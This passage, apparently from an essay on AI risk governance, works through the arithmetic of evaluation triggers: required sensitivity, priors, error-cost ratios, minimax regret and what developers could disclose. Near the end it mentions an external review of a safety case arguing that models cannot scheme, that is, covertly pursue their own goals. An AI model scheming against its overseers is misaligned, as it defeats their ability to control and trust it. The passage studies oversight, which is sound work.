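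The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists should report only how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it. Evaluators could likewise report the probability that a model is dangerous and leave a regulator, or another body accountable to the public, to set the action probability. The separation would be incomplete, because evaluators would still have to decide how much elicitation was enough. Stopping early would save the developer time but increase the risk to outsiders, so evaluators would need to report how much elicitation they had done along with their estimate.

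## How could a trigger be set from costs when there is no curve?

A developer without labelled positives cannot measure its evaluation's sensitivity. The developer can still calculate how sensitive the evaluation would have to be for a negative result to justify going without stronger safeguards, and then ask whether anyone could show that it is that sensitive.

### The sensitivity a negative result needs

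After a negative result, the odds that the model is dangerous are

prior odds × (1 − sensitivity)/specificity.

Going without safeguards costs less than adding them only if these odds are below C_alarm/C_miss, which is the action probability in the form of odds. Solving for sensitivity gives

required sensitivity = 1 − specificity/(prior odds × error-cost ratio).

Kaur derives the same rule for safety tests. A model may be deployed only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than one divided by the cost ratio. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. If unsafe models misbehave on 1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 prompts without any harmful answers. If both rates are 100 times lower, the regulator needs 92,097.

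This example of a capability trigger assumes an error-cost ratio of 100, a specificity of 80% and the priors that follow. With a prior of 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by the cost ratio gives 11.1. Dividing the specificity, 0.8, by 11.1 gives a permitted miss rate of 7.2%, so the evaluation needs a sensitivity of about 93%. As a check, of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 7.2 of those pass, along with 720 of the 900 harmless ones. One dangerous model therefore passes for every 100 harmless ones, which is the limit set by the cost ratio.

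The table repeats the calculation for other priors and cost ratios. The number in brackets is how many known positives the developer would have to test without a miss to show the required sensitivity with 95% confidence.

| Prior | Error-cost ratio 10 | Error-cost ratio 100 | Error-cost ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No test needed | 21% (2) | 92% (37) |
| 10% | 28% (3) | 93% (41) | 99.3% (415) |
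| 30% | 81% (15) | 98% (159) | 99.8% (1,604) |

At a prior of 1% and a ratio of 100, an evaluation barely better than chance is enough. The required sensitivity is 21%, and an evaluation that flagged 20% of models at random would have a sensitivity of 20%. The requirement is so low because the prior is just above the action probability, so slight evidence in the model's favour brings the probability below it. At a ratio of 10, the same prior is already too low to justify safeguards, with or without a test.

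Only the product of the prior odds and the cost ratio matters, as in the slope formula, so a tenfold error in either moves the requirement by about one column. Two experts who disagree only about whether the prior is 1% or 10% would therefore disagree about whether an evaluation with 60% sensitivity can clear a model. *Classification Under Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on antibody tests, handles an uncertain prevalence by giving it a range and adding a third class for results that need more information before anyone can make a meaningful decision. A developer could do the same with a model that it would clear at one end of its range of priors but not at the other.

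Showing with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 92.8% takes 41 positives if all are detected and 64 if one is missed. For 93%, the number with no misses is 42. Demanding 95% confidence is stricter than minimising expected cost, which depends only on the average miss rate the developer expects. If the developer starts out regarding every sensitivity from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its expected miss rate after n detections and no misses is 1/(n + 2), so 12 detections bring it below 7.2%. A developer that has already included its fear of misses in the cost ratio counts that fear twice if it also insists on 95% confidence. A better reason to ask for more than 12 positives is that both 12 and 41 assume the positives resemble real dangerous models and are missed independently of one another, which may not be true of constructed positives.

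### Lowering the trigger or repeating the test

Moving the trigger changes the required sensitivity only a little. With a prior of 10% and a ratio of 100, the requirement is 91% at a specificity of 99% and 95.5% at a specificity of 50%. Lowering the trigger can therefore raise sensitivity above the requirement. In the earlier example, harmless models average 30 points and dangerous ones 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A trigger of 40 has a sensitivity of 84%, which is too low. At 30, sensitivity is 97.7%, so a model that passes can go without safeguards, but half of the harmless models fail. A developer with no curve can't know that 30 is low enough, but it does know that the trigger should be lowered.

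Repeating the evaluation can also help. Suppose the developer runs two independent rounds, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%, and counts a model as positive if either flags it. Sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity falls to 64%. The sensitivity required is now 94%, so a model that passes both rounds can go without safeguards, although passing one would not have been enough.

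Independent trials are hard to achieve. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last answer, has run one trial, and that a second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed. Kaur also warns against judging a procedure only by how often it elicits harm from unsafe models. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure to elicit harm divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, but by only 1.5 if the rates are 90% and 85%.

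### Safeguards by default

Suppose the developer can't raise the evaluation's sensitivity above 80%. With the same assumptions and a prior of 10%, a negative result leaves a 2.7% probability that the model is dangerous, which is above the action probability of about 1%. The developer should add safeguards whatever the result, so the evaluation cannot change the decision.

Among 100 such models, ten are dangerous. Putting safeguards on all 100 causes 90 false alarms. Following the evaluation causes 18 false alarms and two misses, which together are as bad as 218 false alarms, with each miss counted as 100. Safeguards by default are a treat-all policy, as with malaria in young children. Here they do less than half the harm of following a fairly good test.

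The lack of confirmed positives makes this situation more common. If a developer has 20 independent constructed positives and its evaluation finds all of them, it can claim a sensitivity of at least 86% with 95% confidence. With a cost ratio of 100, a negative result is then enough to clear a model only if the prior is below about 5.4%. A developer that insists on this standard of proof could skip the evaluation for a model with a higher prior, at least for this decision.

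*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats evaluation as valuable only insofar as it can prompt a repair. In the deployment it describes, findings arrived every two weeks for five months, while the production system changed three times. The engineers may have been short of time, or the firm may have batched its changes. If a developer applies safeguards by default, evaluations could still show which safeguards a model needs and how fast its abilities are growing.

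Applying the default to every model would be wasteful, because small and old models have very low priors. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a template for arguing that a system isn't capable enough to be unacceptably unsafe. According to the template, the argument is good for systems with low capabilities, but confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. The calculation above treats all negative results alike, although a score far below the trigger is usually stronger evidence than one just below it. A developer could therefore exempt models that score very low and keep the default for the rest.

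An evaluation with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would be worth following again if the prior were below 3.8% and the cost ratio stayed at 100. More expensive safeguards would also help. At a prior of 10%, following the evaluation is better once the cost ratio falls below 36, which would happen if a false alarm cost about 2.8 times as much as assumed. Blocked research, delayed products, lost customers and lost trust could all add to that cost. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* warns that an evaluation that is too strict may leave people less willing to believe it when a real risk emerges.

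The ratio also falls if the safeguards don't work well, as it does when a medical treatment is weak. If they prevented only a third of the harm instead of nearly all of it, a ratio of 100 would become about 33. Developers therefore need two sets of tests, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing both. Tests without safeguards show what the model can do, and tests with them show whether it still helps with dangerous requests.

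A graded response can make the evaluation useful even if the prior and the cost ratio stay the same, because models that test negative still get some protection. Suppose the developer also has a lighter set of safeguards, such as monitoring alone, which costs a tenth as much as the full set and prevents 80% of the harm. The developer applies the full set to models that test positive and the lighter set to those that test negative. If one unit is the cost of a false alarm with full safeguards, the total cost for 100 models is 65 units, compared with 90 for giving every model the full set and 209 for giving every model the lighter set.

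### Choosing when the sensitivity is unknown

So far, the developer has known the sensitivity or at least a lower bound for it. Now suppose it knows only that the evaluation is no worse than chance, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. As before, there are 100 models, the prior is 10%, the specificity is 80% and the cost ratio is initially 100.

*A cap on false alarms.* The developer could follow the Neyman-Pearson approach and allow at most 20% of harmless models to trigger safeguards. It would then use the evaluation at its present trigger. The developer can set this cap without knowing the prior, cost ratio or sensitivity, but the cap rules out applying safeguards to every model without comparing the costs. The total cost could be anywhere from 18 to 818 units. The policy is better than applying safeguards to every model only if sensitivity exceeds 93%, and someone who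 sees only the cap can't know this. If sensitivity were 80%, the cap would be reasonable for cost ratios between about 2 and 36. Below that range the developer should use no safeguards, and above it the developer should apply them to every model.

The *minimax-regret* rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A policy's *regret* is how much more it costs than the best policy would have, given facts the developer doesn't know when choosing. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) credits the rule to Savage in 1951 and adds that averaging over the possibilities may be compelling for someone with a credible prior distribution. The table applies the rule to the example.

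| Policy | Cost if sensitivity is 20% | Cost if sensitivity is 100% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on every model | 90 | 90 | 72 |
| Follow the evaluation | 818 | 18 | 728 |
| No safeguards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 982 |

Under this rule, the developer applies safeguards to every model. The most it can waste is 72 units, which happens if the evaluation turns out to be perfect. If it instead trusted the evaluation, and the evaluation was no better than chance, it would waste 728 units.

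Minimax regret is less pessimistic than the *maximin* rule, which considers only each policy's worst outcome. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* notes that people sometimes confuse the two. The rules recommend different policies if the developer can establish that sensitivity is at least 90%. Following the evaluation then costs 118 units at worst, compared with 90 for safeguards by default, so a developer using maximin would still choose safeguards by default. But the largest regret is now 28 for following the evaluation and 72 for safeguards by default, so a developer using minimax regret would follow the evaluation.

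The minimax-regret choice depends heavily on the ends of the range, which is easy to overlook. In this example, it matches the choice of a developer who assumes that sensitivity is halfway between the lowest and highest possible values. The rule switches to the evaluation once the lowest value reaches 85.6%, because the midpoint is then 92.8%. Someone who wants a particular answer can get it by moving one end of the range. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) proves a similar result for a doctor who has no data and must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment. The choice depends on the midpoint of the possible probabilities of illness, so a doctor with no prior knowledge acts as if the probability were 50%. If the rule were applied to AI models with no limits on the prior, it would put safeguards on any model, however weak, whenever a miss is worse than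 a false alarm.

*A range of cost ratios.* The developer could instead leave the ratio open and report what each policy would cost at several values.

| Error-cost ratio | Safeguards on every model | Evaluation, sensitivity 20% | Evaluation, sensitivity 80% | Evaluation, sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity needed to prefer the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 98 | 38 | 23 | 28% |
| 100 | 90 | 818 | 218 | 68 | 93% |
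| 1,000 | 90 | 8,018 | 2,018 | 518 | 99.3% |

If everyone believes that sensitivity is between 80% and 95%, a reader with a ratio of 10 will prefer the evaluation and a reader with a ratio of 1,000 will prefer safeguards by default. More constructed positives would not change either choice, but they would matter to a reader with a ratio of 100, who needs to know whether sensitivity is above or below 93%.

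This resembles a decision curve. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) rebuilt decision curves around the regret a doctor expects to feel about treating, not treating or following a model. Its measure averages regret over the possible outcomes, whereas minimax regret uses the largest regret. Robust Decision Making is a related, broader method that climate planners use to test each option against many plausible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes its suitability for frontier AI as largely untested.

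A table of cost ratios doesn't settle the decision, so the developer can publish it and then do whatever it had planned. The table also doesn't show that every row assumes a prior of 10%. At a prior of 1%, the last row would require a sensitivity of 92% instead of 99.3%.

The three methods therefore give three answers to the same problem: follow the evaluation, put safeguards on everything, and "it depends". Manski (2013), in *Diagnostic testing and treatment under ambiguity*, shows that the care a doctor should prescribe depends jointly on the doctor's objective, knowledge and decision criterion, and argues that guidelines usually cannot optimise care when knowledge is partial. For AI triggers, the range of cost ratios is the best of the three to publish because it shows where disagreement matters. Minimax regret is better for choosing when nobody will defend a probability for the sensitivity,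 provided the developer publishes the range it used. The cap is the weakest here because it doesn't protect against misses.

Dislike of unknown probabilities can push in the same direction as minimax regret. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) analyses a doctor who dislikes not knowing how probable a disease is. This makes testing more attractive to the doctor if the alternative is no treatment, and less attractive if the alternative is treatment. A developer with the same attitude would be keener to test a model it would otherwise leave without safeguards, and more reluctant to remove existing safeguards because of a test result.

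### What a developer could publish

Some other industries set limits on risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites US aviation, where failures that prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which leave out how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

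*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each of the twelve companies it assessed below 25% for defining how much risk they will tolerate. It argues that a company that states no tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but that outsiders then find the tolerance hard to scrutinise. If a company stated the highest probability of danger it would accept after a negative result, that limit would be an action probability, so it would also reveal the company's error-cost ratio.

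An outsider could check a trigger with five pieces of information. The entries in the table are invented.

| What to publish | Example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off and the date the developer fixed it | 40 points, fixed two months before testing | Whether the developer moved it after seeing the score |
| The prior and its source | 10%, the median of a panel of experts | Whether another reasonable prior would change the decision |
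| The error-cost ratio, or a range | 100, with a range of 30 to 300, counting harm to outsiders | Whether the ratio is defensible and whose costs it includes |
| Results on constructed positives, and how the developer made them | 28 of 30 detected | Whether sensitivity is high enough for a negative result to clear a model |
| The record of alarms | 4 of 20 earlier models flagged, with the response to each | The false-positive rate, and whether alarms lead to safeguards or to a higher cut-off |

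With these entries, the required sensitivity is 93%. The observed rate, 28 of 30, is also 93%, but its 95% lower bound is only about 80%. An outsider could conclude that the developer has not yet shown that a negative result justifies releasing a model without safeguards. An outsider who doesn't accept the developer's figures can still use them as a starting point and change the ratio. At a ratio of 30, the required sensitivity would fall to 76%, and the evidence would be good enough if the constructed positives were representative. At 300, it would rise to 98%.

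Recent proposals cover most of this list. Kaur's reporting template includes the cost ratio, the prior odds and the rate at which the test elicits harm from a model known to have the capability. If no feasible number of harmless answers could certify a model, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Current reporting falls far short of this. In a preliminary review of nine published documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

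In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts to draw up a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers which results would rule a capability in or out, what would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. It also covers the model version, the elicitation methods, the uncertainty in the scores and the time allowed for interpreting them before release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the checklist to compare three reports from spring 2025. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the checklist grades reporting, so a poor evaluation can still score well. It doesn't include a prior or a cost ratio, and neither proposal includes a record of past alarms.

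Outsiders also need to know which decision the evaluation informed, because if nobody can connect a result to a decision, there is no trigger to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not capable of scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals). The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or intended it only as research.

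Some details, such as which laboratory tasks a model fails, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent body, which would then publish a statement about what it had seen. Brundage and colleagues propose redacted audit reports for the public and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. The prior, the cost ratio and the count of past alarms seem much less sensitive.

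Developers may have other reasons for leaving these numbers out. Critics could accuse a company that publishes a ratio of putting a price on lives, and a precise commitment is easier to break. California's SB-53, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, which may encourage vague wording. There is also a reasonable objection to the method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. That is a good reason to publish a range instead of treating a ratio of 100 as a measurement.
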